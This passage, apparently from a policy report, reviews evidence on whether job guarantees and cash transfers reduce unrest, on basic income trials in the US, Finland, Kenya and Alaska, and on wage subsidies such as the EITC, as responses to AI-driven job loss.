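India's rural job guarantee offers 100 days of work a year at the minimum wage. Thiemo Fetzer's *Non-Technical Summary* explains why it might reduce violence. Much of India's farming depends on the monsoon, and a poor one used to lower farm wages, which made it easier for insurgents to find support. Fetzer compared the link between rainfall and violence in each district before and after the scheme began, and found that the link disappeared once the scheme was in place.

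The scheme worked as insurance because people turned to it mainly when they needed it. When rainfall was 1 per cent higher, participation was about 0.46 per cent lower. Farm wages also no longer fell after bad monsoons, which helped labourers who never joined.

Other studies of the same scheme found a more complicated pattern. *Fighting Maoist violence with promises*, by Khanna and Zimmermann, found that violence between the government and Maoist insurgents rose at first, mainly because the police attacked more often. Villagers who had a better opinion of the state may have told the police more about the insurgents. Over a longer period, *(When) Do Anti-Poverty Programs Reduce Violence?* (2014) found a large fall in Maoist violence, but almost entirely in districts where local government could run the scheme well.

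Evidence from Ethiopia covers protests and riots as well as armed conflict. The country's Productive Safety Net Programme reaches about eight million people. Most live in households that do public works, such as terracing hillsides, for cash or food worth about 15 per cent of what the household consumes. *Can social assistance reduce violent conflict and civil unrest?* (Hirvonen, Machado and Simons, 2024) compares 247 districts that had the programme with 370 that did not, before and after it began in 2005.

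The programme reduced the chance that a district had a protest or riot in a given year by 2.6 percentage points, or 47 per cent. Almost all of this effect occurred between 2014 and 2018, when large anti-government protests spread through the regions of Oromia and Amhara. Hirvonen and colleagues found no clear change in battles and attacks on civilians, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest fall.

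They also looked for the reason. The work did not seem to keep people too busy to protest. Unlike the Indian scheme, the programme did not weaken the link between bad weather and unrest. But people in the programme came to trust the government more, which supports the idea that help can make a state seem fair.

Fear could produce the same pattern. In 2010 Human Rights Watch reported that Ethiopian officials had withheld benefits from this programme and others from opposition supporters. People who depended on the programme may have stayed at home, and told interviewers that they trusted the government, because they were afraid of losing their food. The programme would then have reduced unrest, but the calm would not be evidence that people were content.

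### Cash and village projects in the Philippines

Two programmes run by the same Philippine government department had opposite effects on violence. One gave poor families with children about $200 to $370 a year, on condition that the children went to school and were vaccinated. To evaluate it, the World Bank randomly chose 65 of 130 villages to start receiving cash in 2009, while the other 65 had to wait until 2011.

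Because villages were chosen at random to receive cash, this study has the strongest design of those on cash and violence in the Philippines. Crost, Felter and Johnston (2014) used military records to compare the villages in *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict and Insurgent Influence*. According to Stanford News' *Cash aid to households is most effective in reducing insurgency threats*, villages that received cash had over 50 per cent fewer violent incidents, and insurgents' influence there fell by nearly a third. Violence did not increase in nearby villages, so the insurgents had apparently not just moved there.

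This result is based on few incidents. In earlier years a village had about 0.1 incidents a year, or six or seven a year across 65 villages, so a few attacks more or fewer would change the percentage a lot. The effect may also have been brief, since a later version of *Conditional Cash Transfers, Civil Conflict, and Insurgent Influence* reports the fall in incidents for the first nine months only.

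Crost and colleagues could not tell whether the cash made people less willing to join the insurgents or more willing to inform on them. One official told the researchers that wives in Basilan province had pressed their husbands to hand in their guns because they feared the family would lose its payments. This is only an anecdote, but it clearly illustrates having something to lose.

The other programme gave towns money for small public works, such as roads, that villagers chose at meetings. Only the poorest quarter of towns in each province qualified. In *Aid Under Fire*, Crost, Felter and Johnston (2012) compared towns that barely qualified with towns that barely missed qualifying, because the two groups should otherwise have been alike. The towns that qualified had 0.07 to 0.11 more casualties a month. The average town had 0.08, so violence roughly doubled.

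Most of the extra casualties came in the six months before the projects were due to start, when officials were explaining the programme and no money had arrived. Most of the victims were government forces, and insurgents usually started the fighting. Crost and colleagues think the insurgents wanted to scare towns out of joining, because a successful programme would make the government more popular. Some towns did drop out. Aid paid by bank transfer is harder for insurgents to attack than aid that involves building sites and public meetings.

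However, cash transfers can also increase conflict. In Niger, the government chose at random which of nearly 4,000 villages would receive transfers. The published version of *Cash and Conflict* (Premand and Rohner, 2024) found no calming effect and a short-term increase of 0.63 percentage points in conflict events, largely because of attacks by foreign rebel groups. Such groups may not care what local people earn, because they recruit elsewhere.

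### How much of this applies to rich countries

Rich countries have no rebel armies recruiting members, so cash can't keep many people from joining one, and insurgents won't attack welfare programs. Most rich countries also already prevent the kind of hunger that led to food riots in eighteenth-century England. An extra $300 a year can change what a poor Filipino family eats, but a laid-off American programmer would hardly notice it.

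Feeling fairly treated is more likely to matter everywhere. In a 2019 study of Britain, Fetzer found that support for the anti-EU party UKIP rose more among people and places that lost more from welfare cuts after 2010. People who lost out showed their anger mostly by voting, as workers exposed to robots had done.

Generous policies don't always win people over. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced sickness, accident and old-age insurance in the 1880s, partly to draw workers away from socialism, but the Social Democrats' share of the vote rose from 6 per cent in 1881 to almost 20 per cent in 1890. The Social Democrats were also angry about a ban on their organisations, which remained in place after the insurance was introduced.

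None of these studies compares cash with jobs in the same place, so they can't show which is better at preventing unrest. The Indian and Ethiopian schemes paid people to work and seem to have helped. Cash reduced violence in the Philippines but not in Niger. These differences probably depend more on who was fighting and how well officials ran the programmes than on whether people had to work for the money.

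A good job gives people more to lose than a payment does, including status and company. But workers can also organise with their colleagues and refuse to work, as the French strikers did. In Marienthal, unemployed people gave up politics. A government that cared only about preventing unrest might therefore prefer to pay people to stay at home, even if many of them would rather work. Pointless compulsory work might be riskier than either a good job or a payment, because it brings resentful people together without giving them a job they value.

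### Whether support rewards threats

If a government helps the poor because it is afraid of riots, other groups may learn that they can get help by making threats. Money would also go to the people the government feared most, such as young men in the capital, rather than to those most in need.

Governments have often responded to unrest by expanding relief. The historian John Bohstedt has described how riots in England led the authorities to provide more of it. In *Regulating the Poor* (1971), the American social scientists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that governments expand relief out of fear when the poor become disorderly and cut it back once calm returns.

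The objection that public support rewards rioting is strongest against payments made in response to a particular riot or threat, and much weaker against a permanent right to support based on need. If everyone below a certain income gets the same amount whether or not anyone riots, nobody gains by rioting. Disorder can still lead a government to create such a right, but refusing it for that reason would punish millions of people for what a few thousand did. Governments also have good reason to listen to peaceful protest, which is not a threat.

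A payment that keeps a displaced worker's children fed and housed is worth having even if that worker would never have rioted. The evidence that public support prevents unrest is mixed and comes mostly from countries very unlike the ones now building AI. The evidence that giving people money makes them less poor is much stronger, so a government would do better to choose a programme for its effect on poverty and treat any reduction in unrest as a bonus.

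## Basic income

A basic income goes to every adult, with no work requirement or means test, so officials don't have to work out who lost a job to a machine. No country has a permanent basic income, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), but governments and charities have tested versions of it on thousands of people.

### How much, for whom and instead of what

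Andrew Yang proposed $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year, for every American adult when he ran for president in 2020. With no other income, an adult living alone would still be poor, because the federal poverty line for one person in 2026 is about $16,000. A couple would receive $24,000, which is above their poverty line of a little under $22,000. A couple with two children would need about $33,000, so they would be poor unless the children received something too.

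The effect on poverty also depends on what the payment replaces. The average retired American worker gets about $2,000 a month from Social Security, the public pension, so a basic income of $1,000 that replaced it would halve that worker's pension. Some supporters want a basic income to replace most other benefits, and others want a smaller payment on top of them, so plans with the same name can have opposite effects on the poor.

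### Gross cost, net cost and the negative income tax

The gross cost of a basic income is the payment multiplied by the number of adults. But most people who receive the payment also pay tax, so part of the money goes back to the people who paid it. In a country of three adults who earn nothing, $40,000 and $110,000, the government could pay each of them $12,000 and cover the cost with a flat tax of 24 per cent on earnings.

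| Earnings | Tax paid | Grant received | Gain or loss | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 | $12,000 |
| $40,000 | $9,600 | $12,000 | +$2,400 | $42,400 |
| $110,000 | $26,400 | $12,000 | −$14,400 | $95,600 |
| Total: $150,000 | $36,000 | $36,000 | $0 | $150,000 |

The gross cost is $36,000, but the net cost, the amount that moves from one person to another, is only $14,400. The other $21,600 goes back to the two earners who paid it.

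A negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman popularised in the 1960s, pays or collects only the difference. It would send $12,000 to the first person and $2,400 to the second, and collect $14,400 from the third. Everyone would end up with the same amount as under the basic income, but the programme would look less than half as big in the government's accounts. But officials have to know what people earn before they can pay them. Someone who loses a job in March might wait weeks for a larger payment, whereas a basic income would arrive as usual and the tax office would settle the difference later.

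A low net cost doesn't mean low taxes. In both systems, the second person loses 24 cents of each extra dollar earned, on top of the taxes that pay for schools and roads.

The United States has about 270 million adults, so paying each of them $1,000 a month would have a gross cost of $3.24 trillion a year. That equals 46 per cent of the roughly $7.0 trillion the federal government spent in the 2025 fiscal year, or 62 per cent of the roughly $5.2 trillion it collected. Americans reported a little over $15 trillion of income on their tax returns for 2023. A flat tax of about 21 per cent on all of it, on top of existing taxes, would cover the payments. If incomes were spread as they are in the three-person country, the net cost would be about $1.3 trillion.

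The payments would cost about a tenth of American GDP today. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, they would cost about 7 per cent of a $44.4 trillion economy, but more of the tax would have to come from the owners of capital.

Countries that own little AI would have few AI owners to tax to fund a basic income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites Harari for the view that if machines could do all work, a basic income would have to be global. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to Californian software would get nothing from an American basic income, and nobody has a serious plan for one that would reach her.

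### The OpenResearch trial

OpenResearch, which Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the most thorough American trial in parts of Texas and Illinois from November 2020 to October 2023. Two non-profit organisations paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 randomly selected people and $50 a month to a control group of 2,000. The participants were aged 21 to 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900, which the larger payment raised by 40 per cent.

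*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. Recipients' partners cut their hours by a similar amount. A household lost about 28 cents of other income for each dollar of payment, so the extra $11,400 a year raised its total income by about $8,200.

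The estimated effect on employment is 2.3 percentage points in the surveys and 6.6 points in employers' reports to the state, which miss some contract and gig work. Vivalt and colleagues prefer an estimate of 4.1 points because it combines the two sources. The employment gap between recipients and the control group widened during the trial and may have begun to close near the end, when recipients looked harder for work.

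Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Supporters often hope that extra cash will let people hold out for a better job, retrain or start a business. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but few if any more of them started one. They didn't find better jobs, and the number who earned degrees didn't rise significantly.

Recipients reported higher well-being in the first year, then fell back to the level of the control group. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern for stress and food security. Recipients went to hospitals and dentists more often, but their physical health did not improve, and their mental health improved only in the first year.

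Their politics hardly changed either. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports no significant effect on voting, party loyalty, trust in institutions or support for democracy. Recipients became slightly warmer towards their state's governor and towards other racial groups, perhaps because they were in a better mood. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* adds some evidence that they came to see work as more important, the opposite of what critics of free money would expect. The money came from charities, so the trial can't show whether people would trust a government more if it paid them.

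### A hundred smaller trials

*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counted 122 American trials between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Thirty of the trials assigned people at random and published results on employment. On average, the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points.

That average is misleading because it gives a trial with 100 recipients as much weight as one with 3,202. Half of the 30 trials had 151 recipients or fewer, and their estimates ranged from a 19-point fall in employment to a 20-point rise, which is mostly noise. Where Corinth and Mayhew could check, the trials lost track of 37 per cent of their participants on average. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points. One of the four, in Los Angeles, lost track of more than half its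 participants, but the OpenResearch trial lost very few and gave a similar result.

People also worked somewhat less in the older American trials of a negative income tax, which ran from 1968 to 1982. Philip Robins's 1985 review put the reduction at about two weeks of full-time work a year for husbands and three for wives and single mothers. Those payments shrank as earnings rose, so they gave people two reasons to work less: a higher income and a smaller reward for working.

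### Finland, Kenya and Alaska

Finland's basic income experiment tested looser benefit rules more than extra money. In 2017 and 2018, the government paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58, according to *Basic income experiment* (2020) by Kela, the national benefits agency. The payment replaced an unemployment benefit of the same size, but recipients no longer had to look for a job and kept the money if they found one.

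In *Removing welfare traps* (2022), Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen calculated that Finland's basic income experiment reduced the share of pay that people lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits when they took a full-time job by 23 percentage points. Someone who took a job at €2,000 a month would be €460 a month better off than under the old rules. Yet recipients worked no more days than other unemployed people in the first year. The official *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* found that recipients worked six more days than the comparison group over a later one-year period. By then the government had begun to penalise other unemployed people who did too little to find work, which the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Results of the basic income experiment* (2020) says complicates the comparison.

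Finnish recipients were more satisfied with their lives and under less mental strain, and Big Issue reported that they trusted other people and institutions more. Only 31 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the control group answered the survey, so those who felt better may have been more likely to reply. *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* found some support for the mental health result in official records, which showed that recipients used fewer psychiatric drugs during the trial, though this effect largely faded afterwards.

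*Policy feedback and voter turnout*, by Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, also found from records that turnout among Finnish recipients rose by about 3 percentage points in municipal elections, and by 6 to 8 points among those who vote only some of the time. The American payments had no such effect. This may be because the Finnish money came from the state and freed people from its supervision. If so, how a government pays people may affect their politics more than how much it pays.

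In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly is running the closest thing to a real basic income. Every adult in 44 villages is to receive $0.75 a day for 12 years. Adults in 80 other villages got the same amount for two years, those in 71 villages got a lump sum of about $500, and 100 villages got nothing. The long-term payment comes to $22.50 a month, which is below the extreme poverty line. *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study* puts that line at $33.

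*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports results after about two years. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly. People in the long-term villages did not work less overall, but they moved from waged farm labour to self-employment. The number of non-farm businesses rose by 25 per cent, and depression fell substantially. The single payment helped businesses about as much as the long-term one, which suggests that villagers mainly lacked money to invest. That is not the main problem for a laid-off accountant in Ohio. The payments reduced hunger during the pandemic, but according to J-PAL's *The Effects Of A Universal Basic Income In Kenya*, they did not replace all the income people lost.

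Alaska has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from an investment fund built from oil revenue since 1982. The dividend is permanent and nearly universal, but at $1,606 in 2019 it covers only a month's rent, which gives hardly anyone a reason to leave a job. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no effect on total employment and some increase in part-time work, while Robert Feinberg and Daniel Kuehn found modest reductions in work.

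### Why the trials reveal little about an economy short of jobs

In all these places, most people who wanted work could expect to find some. The American trials also took place during or just after the pandemic, and low-paid workers' wages were rising fast during the OpenResearch trial. A recipient could quit a bad job expecting to find another.

If jobs are scarce, people who work less because of a basic income do less harm. Suppose 120 people want work and employers have 100 jobs, so 20 people will be out of work whatever happens. If a basic income leads five workers to quit, five of the unemployed can take their places, provided that they can do the work, and total employment stays at 100. In an economy with a job for everyone, the same five resignations would leave five jobs empty.

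The trials may also understate both the benefits and the dangers. Most recipients in Texas and Illinois had household earnings to add the money to, while someone permanently shut out of work might have to live on $12,000 a year. But people who know the money will stop in three years have a reason to stay employable. Corinth and Mayhew warn that a permanent, universal payment could change education, training and attitudes to work in ways that wouldn't show up in a short trial. The American trials also didn't tax anyone to raise the money, and they paid too few people to affect wages or rents.

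### Support that does not depend on finding work

The main attraction of a basic income in an economy short of jobs is that it reaches people other programmes miss. A wage subsidy helps only people with a job. Unemployment insurance usually requires past employment and runs out. A graduate who has never found a job because software does entry-level work may qualify for neither.

The British economist Guy Standing makes a broader case in the World Economic Forum's *The precariat, populism and robots*, which he wrote shortly before Donald Trump first took office. Standing's "precariat" consists of people with insecure jobs and low, unpredictable pay. Many of them work, so they aren't yet an underclass, but he argues that the benefit system helps keep them poor. Those who leave benefits for a low-paid job can lose 80 per cent or more of what they earn.

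Delays in restarting benefits make short jobs even less attractive. Suppose an unemployed woman gets $200 a week in benefits and someone offers her four weeks of work at $300 a week. If she takes it, her benefits stop and take six weeks to restart after the job ends. Over the ten weeks she receives $1,200, compared with $2,000 if she had stayed at home. With a basic income of $200 a week, she would receive $3,200 before tax if she took the job.

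Standing also thinks a basic income would free people from domination, because they could refuse to work for a bad boss. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial did not end up in better jobs, which is evidence against his view, but they were competing with people who had no such payment. If everyone could afford to refuse bad jobs, employers might have to offer more, and no trial of 1,000 people could detect that effect. Employers would have less need to offer more if there were too few jobs, because someone else would usually accept the work.

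The large American trials since Standing wrote suggest that people do less paid work when they receive the payments, so he was wrong, at least for the United States, to say that trials show them doing more. His argument for precaution holds up better. He accepted that the evidence for mass displacement was mixed but still wanted the payment as insurance. A government that already pays every adult a small sum could raise it within weeks if jobs disappeared, instead of designing a new programme during a crisis.

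A basic income would not slow the displacement of workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate too much because each bears only part of the resulting loss in sales. If a worker who loses her job cuts her spending by $20,000, spread evenly across ten firms, the firm that replaced her loses only $2,000 of sales. A basic income raises everyone's spending by the same amount but doesn't change how much a worker loses when she is replaced. Wage insurance reduces that loss because only displaced workers receive it.

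### City Journal's argument that the payment would create an underclass

The most direct attack on basic income is *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, published in May 2026 in City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. The article argues that AI won't cause mass unemployment, because human wants are infinite, but that panic about unemployment could lead politicians to pay people not to work. Small payments reduce work a little, and large ones reduce it more. The article adds that a generous basic income would support people who already don't work, a group in which it says drug use and crime are unusually common, and would draw others into the same way of life. It recommends that governments cut the regulations that make workers expensive, remove barriers to changing jobs and offer some retraining.

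City Journal uses "underclass" in its 1980s sense, which refers to behaviour as much as exclusion. Its main historical example is the 1996 welfare reform, after which many single mothers went to work. But under the old system, a mother lost close to a dollar of benefit for each extra dollar she earned, so a job often left her hardly better off. A basic income isn't reduced when the recipient earns more. The reform also added work requirements and time limits, at a time when employers were hiring.

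There is some evidence that larger payments reduce work more. Corinth and Mayhew cite a study of American lottery winners, who earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income, nearly twice the loss for households in the OpenResearch trial. Across the 30 trials, however, payments that were larger relative to recipients' income did not reduce employment more. A fall in employment of about 4 percentage points is a real drawback, but it is far too small to amount to a class of people who never work.

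The argument also assumes that jobs will remain plentiful, which unlimited wants don't guarantee. If jobs become scarce, withholding a basic income will make people poorer without helping them find work. City Journal makes a stronger case against introducing a basic income too early. A 20-year-old who turns down a dull first job in a healthy economy may miss the experience that leads to a better one, and a permanent payment would let her put off work for longer than any trial has.

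### Status and purpose

Money doesn't replace everything a job provides. The people of Marienthal lost their daily routine and their interest in public life along with their wages, and a larger benefit might not have restored either. We can't tell from the trials whether a basic income would prevent such losses, because hardly anyone in them lost a job to a machine. Kenyan recipients became less depressed while they were building businesses. In Texas and Illinois, where people mostly gained leisure, the improvement in well-being had disappeared by the second year.

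This objection shows that a basic income may not fully solve exclusion, but it is a weak argument against paying one, because people without jobs are worse off if they also have no money. The money would also support people who volunteer or care for a relative, which Standing counts as work that the economy fails to reward. Whether these activities would bring the same respect as a paid job probably depends on how many other people still have one.

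### Prices and rents

Whether rising prices would make a basic income worthless, a common worry, depends largely on how the government funds it. Printing $3.24 trillion a year would raise prices a great deal. If taxes funded the payment, most of the extra spending by people who gained would replace spending by people who paid. Prices could still rise somewhat, because poorer households spend more of each dollar. The largest increases would be for things that poorer households buy and firms can't easily supply more of.

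Kenya provides the best test of whether payments raise local prices, because the money came from outside and added about 15 per cent to village spending. Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in consumer prices, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful rise. But villagers' estimates of their land's value rose by more than the cash they had received, partly because they had improved the land and probably also because the villages had become better places to live. Most villagers owned their land, so they gained. In a city where most poor people rent and housing is hard to build, landlords could take part of each payment by raising rents.

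### Who controls the payment

People without jobs would depend on whoever sets the amount of a basic income. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, cut the state's yearly dividend to residents from about $2,050 to $1,022 to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Alaskans with jobs still had their wages, but anyone living on the dividend alone would have lost half their income.

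*A Framework for Understanding the Convergence of Geopolitical Fragmentation* (2026) predicts that a basic income would settle at the minimum needed to prevent unrest. It says elites have shared wealth in the past because they needed workers, needed customers, feared revolution, and felt moral pressure. AI could remove the need for workers, and also the need for customers if a small rich class bought enough to keep the economy going. Armed drones and surveillance could remove the fear of revolution. The paper argues that moral pressure has never been enough by itself. Its examples of minimal payments include Rome's grain dole, the English Poor Laws, Bismarck's social insurance and Roosevelt's New Deal. The modern version would be a subsistence payment, accompanied by endless cheap entertainment.

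The prediction doesn't follow from the argument. If machines can suppress any revolt, the elite has no reason to pay even a subsistence grant to prevent one. If the elite still fears unrest enough to pay for calm, the poor have some power and may be able to bargain for more.

The historical examples are also selective. In 1972, an election year, Congress raised Social Security pensions by 20 per cent for people who were very unlikely to revolt. Politicians compete for pensioners' votes. A basic income would go to about 270 million people in the United States, most of them voters, which would make it harder to cut than a benefit for the poor alone. The *Framework* paper accepts that democracies might introduce a generous payment while the elite still has to fear revolt, but argues that democratic institutions are weakening too fast. This is the stronger part of its case, because a basic income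 protects people only while they can remove a government that cuts it.

Even if the payment is never cut, recipients could fall steadily behind. Suppose it is $12,000, a fifth of the average income of $60,000. If the law raised it only in line with prices and average real income grew tenfold, the payment would still buy what it buys today but would be only a fiftieth of the average income. Recipients would have almost no share in what the machines produced. Fixing the payment as a percentage of national income would prevent this, but it would also cut the payment in a recession, when people need it most.

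## Wage subsidies and other support for paid work

A wage subsidy tops up low pay with public money. Governments can pay it to employers or to workers. Edmund Phelps, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, proposed in *Rewarding Work* (1997) that employers receive a payment for each low-wage worker, with larger payments for lower wages. The United States pays workers through the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which arrives once a year with the tax refund. Oren Cass, the founder of the think tank American Compass, would also pay workers, but for each hour worked and in every paycheck.

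Cass's subsidy covers half the gap between the market wage and a target wage, such as $15 an hour. If employers will pay someone $6 an hour, the government adds $4.50 and the worker gets $10.50. If automation cuts the market wage to $1, the government adds $7 and the worker gets $8.

| Market wage | Hourly subsidy | Worker's hourly pay | Public cost of a full-time job for a year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
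| $12 | $1.50 | $13.50 | $3,000 |
| $6 | $4.50 | $10.50 | $9,000 |
| $1 | $7.00 | $8.00 | $14,000 |
| $0 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $15,000 |

Subsidizing ten million jobs would cost $90 billion a year at a market wage of $6 an hour and $140 billion at $1, and more people would qualify as wages fell. Employers could pay these wages only if Congress lowered the federal minimum wage, which is $7.25 an hour.

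At a market wage of $1 an hour, the government spends $14,000 a year to keep someone in a job that produces $2,000 worth of goods. Andrew Yang's proposed basic income of $12,000 would cost less and leave that person's time free.

Some people can't get a job even if they offer to work for nothing. A beginner makes mistakes and needs equipment, insurance and a supervisor's time. If these cost a firm $3 an hour more than the beginner's work brings in, the firm won't hire him at any wage, so there is no wage for the government to top up. The government could cover the $3 loss as well as the wage, but it would then be paying for work that makes the firm less productive. AI could put more people in this position, for example if human checking slowed down software that rarely made mistakes.

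### Who gains when employers cut pay

In theory, it makes no difference whether the government pays a wage subsidy to the employer or to the worker. With a $4.50 subsidy, the employer spends $6 and the worker receives $10.50 either way.

Either way, employers may gain part of the subsidy by paying less. If an employer cuts a $6 wage to $5, Cass's subsidy rises from $4.50 to $5, so the worker loses only 50 cents. The employer saves $1, and taxpayers cover the other 50 cents. Speenhamland's top-ups gave farmers an even stronger incentive to cut wages, because labourers lost nothing when their wages fell.

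How much of a wage subsidy employers capture by lowering wages depends on how strongly workers and employers respond to pay. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in take-home pay brings 0.5 per cent more labour onto the market, and a 1 per cent fall in wages leads employers to hire 1 per cent more. In the simplest model, employers' share of the subsidy is the first response divided by the sum of the two, which is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or a third. They get none of it if the subsidy draws nobody into work, and all of it if they won't hire anyone extra however far wages fall.

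*Is the EITC Equivalent to an NIT?* (Rothstein, 2009) used a more detailed version of this model to simulate a small expansion of the EITC, based on American women in the early 1990s. Under Rothstein's preferred assumptions, employers gained 36 cents of each extra dollar through lower wages. Mothers gained the equivalent of 83 cents, and women without children lost 18 cents because they competed for the same jobs but didn't qualify for the expanded credit. Single mothers did worse than other mothers, with employers capturing 55 per cent of the extra money meant for them.

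A negative income tax had the opposite effect in the simulation. Some people worked less, which made labour scarcer and raised wages, so employers lost 55 cents for each dollar the government spent. Rothstein assumed how strongly workers and employers would respond instead of measuring it, and he left out the taxes that would pay for either programme. But Watson (2020) later reached a similar estimate for the EITC, with wages falling by 28 to 37 cents for each new dollar of spending.

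*The Earned Income Tax Credit* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2015) treats the credit and the minimum wage as complements, because a minimum wage limits how far employers can cut pay in response to the credit. But if automation pushes the value of people's work below the minimum wage, the credit can't create jobs for them.

Lower wages also have some benefit in an economy short of jobs, because they lead employers to hire more people. Where machines already do part of a task, workers might keep nearly the whole subsidy. If competition from a machine caps the wage at $6 an hour, more people can take up the task without pushing the wage down, because they replace machines instead of competing with one another for a fixed number of jobs.

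### Whether the EITC brings people into work

The EITC began in 1975 as a relatively small subsidy to offset the payroll tax (Jacob Bastian, Brookings, 2025). It has grown a great deal since. In 2026 a single mother of two receives 40 cents for each dollar she earns, up to a maximum credit of about $7,300 a year. Once she earns more than about $24,000, the credit shrinks by 21 cents for each extra dollar.

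Unlike Cass's subsidy, the EITC shrinks when very low wages fall further. Working full time, this mother would get a credit of $4,800 at $6 an hour and $800 at $1 an hour. Workers without children get at most about $660, and those under 25 usually get nothing, so the credit would do little for the young people who are losing access to office jobs.

Most economists have thought that the EITC draws single mothers into work. The National Academies' *Pathways to Reduce Child Poverty* (2026) reviewed nine studies, all of which found a positive effect. Studies generally find that raising the average credit by $1,000 increases unmarried mothers' employment by 4 to 8 percentage points.

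*The EITC and the Extensive Margin* (Kleven, 2019) challenged this consensus by examining every federal and state expansion since 1975. In the late 1960s, single mothers were about 14 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than single women without children. The gap was about the same in the early 1990s, despite three federal reforms. It closed within about five years of Congress expanding the credit in 1993, and hardly changed after that. The published version (2024) reports that about 500 estimates for the other reforms are spread evenly around zero.

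Kleven thinks the rise in mothers' employment after 1993 came mainly from a booming economy and the welfare reforms of the 1990s. Employment rose by about 10 percentage points among mothers with one child, 15 among those with two, 20 among those with three and almost 30 among those with four or more. The 1993 law offered mothers of two and mothers of four the same credit, so the credit can't easily explain why employment rose more among mothers of four. Welfare reform can explain the difference, because mothers with more children had been more likely to receive welfare.

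*Welfare Reform and the Earned Income Tax Credit in the 1990s* (Looney, 2026) repeated four influential studies and reached the same conclusion. The EITC's estimated effect fell to zero once Looney accounted for how many mothers in each group had been on welfare. Brookings' *Rethinking the 1990s "EITC success story"* gives the underlying figures. Before the reforms, 26 per cent of mothers with two or more children were on welfare and not working, compared with 13 per cent of mothers with one child. Employment later rose by 17 percentage points among mothers with two or more children and by 7 points among those with one.

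Schanzenbach and Strain (2020), in *Employment Effects of the Earned Income Tax Credit*, also studied every federal expansion of the credit and found robust evidence that the expansions raised employment. Kleven replies that their estimates are outliers among the many that reasonable methods produce. The National Academies list Kleven's study as an exception and do not count it among their nine studies. But much of the research concerns the 1990s, and if welfare reform distorted the results from that period, the agreement among those nine studies is much weaker evidence than it appears.

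Randomised trials avoid this problem, though few have tested anything like the EITC. Paycheck Plus offered low-income single adults without dependent children a bonus of up to $2,000 a year for three years. MDRC, which ran the trial, reports that more than 6,000 people enrolled in New York and half of them were eligible for the bonus. The National Academies report that employment rose slightly among women and the most disadvantaged men in New York, but did not rise in a second trial in Atlanta.

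A Canadian trial tested a subsidy much like Cass's, paying welfare recipients half the gap between their earnings and a fixed benchmark if they found full-time work within a year. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) notes that the subsidy raised employment and earnings and paid for itself, while Kleven adds that the effects did not last. Rothstein cites a study in which the net benefit could be positive or negative, depending on whether researchers counted the effects on the rest of the labour market.

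Kleven's and Rothstein's criticisms also weaken each other. A subsidy lowers wages by drawing more people into work, so if Kleven is right that the EITC draws in hardly anyone, employers capture hardly any of it. The credit would then be a good way to give money to working families, but it would do little to increase employment. Schanzenbach and Strain write that it typically lifts millions of children out of poverty each year.

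None of the studies the National Academies reviewed tested whether incentives matter less when jobs are scarce. Evidence from the pandemic suggests they do. More generous unemployment insurance seems to have discouraged little or no work in 2020, when unemployment was very high, and somewhat more in 2021. If automation leaves too few jobs, a bigger reward for finding one may mostly change who gets hired.

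### When extra work hardly pays

Each programme may have a moderate phase-out rate (the benefit lost per extra dollar earned), but the combined rate may be very high for someone who uses several.

Suppose a single mother receives the EITC, food aid and help with her rent. When she earns an extra dollar, her tax credit falls by 21 cents, her food aid by 24 cents and her rent support by 30 cents, and she pays about 8 cents in payroll tax. That leaves her with about 17 cents. If she works ten more hours a week at $15 an hour, she keeps about $25.50 of the extra $150, which may not cover child care for those hours.

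Most people don't face rates this high. The National Academies cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that low- and moderate-income taxpayers lose an average of 31 per cent of extra earnings, and that rates are highest near the poverty line.

A lower phase-out rate lets workers keep more of each extra dollar they earn, but it costs the government more. A benefit of $12,000 that shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned ends at earnings of $24,000. If it shrinks by 25 cents, it ends at $48,000, so many more households receive some benefit and more workers lose part of it as they earn more. A government that wants both a generous minimum and a low phase-out rate therefore needs a large budget.

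High phase-out rates may reduce work less than this arithmetic suggests. The National Academies found that tax credits mostly affect whether single mothers and low-income people work at all, and have little effect on how many hours they work.

Cass's subsidy tops up each hour by the same amount, so it doesn't penalise working more hours. But a worker who gets a $1 raise keeps only 50 cents of it. The subsidy also invites fraud. Someone who works 30 hours at $10 earns $300 and should receive a $75 subsidy. If the employer reports 60 hours at $5, the pay is still $300 but the subsidy rises to $300.

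### Wage insurance

Wage insurance temporarily pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. An American programme offered it to workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs because of foreign trade and whose new jobs paid no more than $50,000 a year. It covered half the difference for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. A worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 a year received $5,000 a year.

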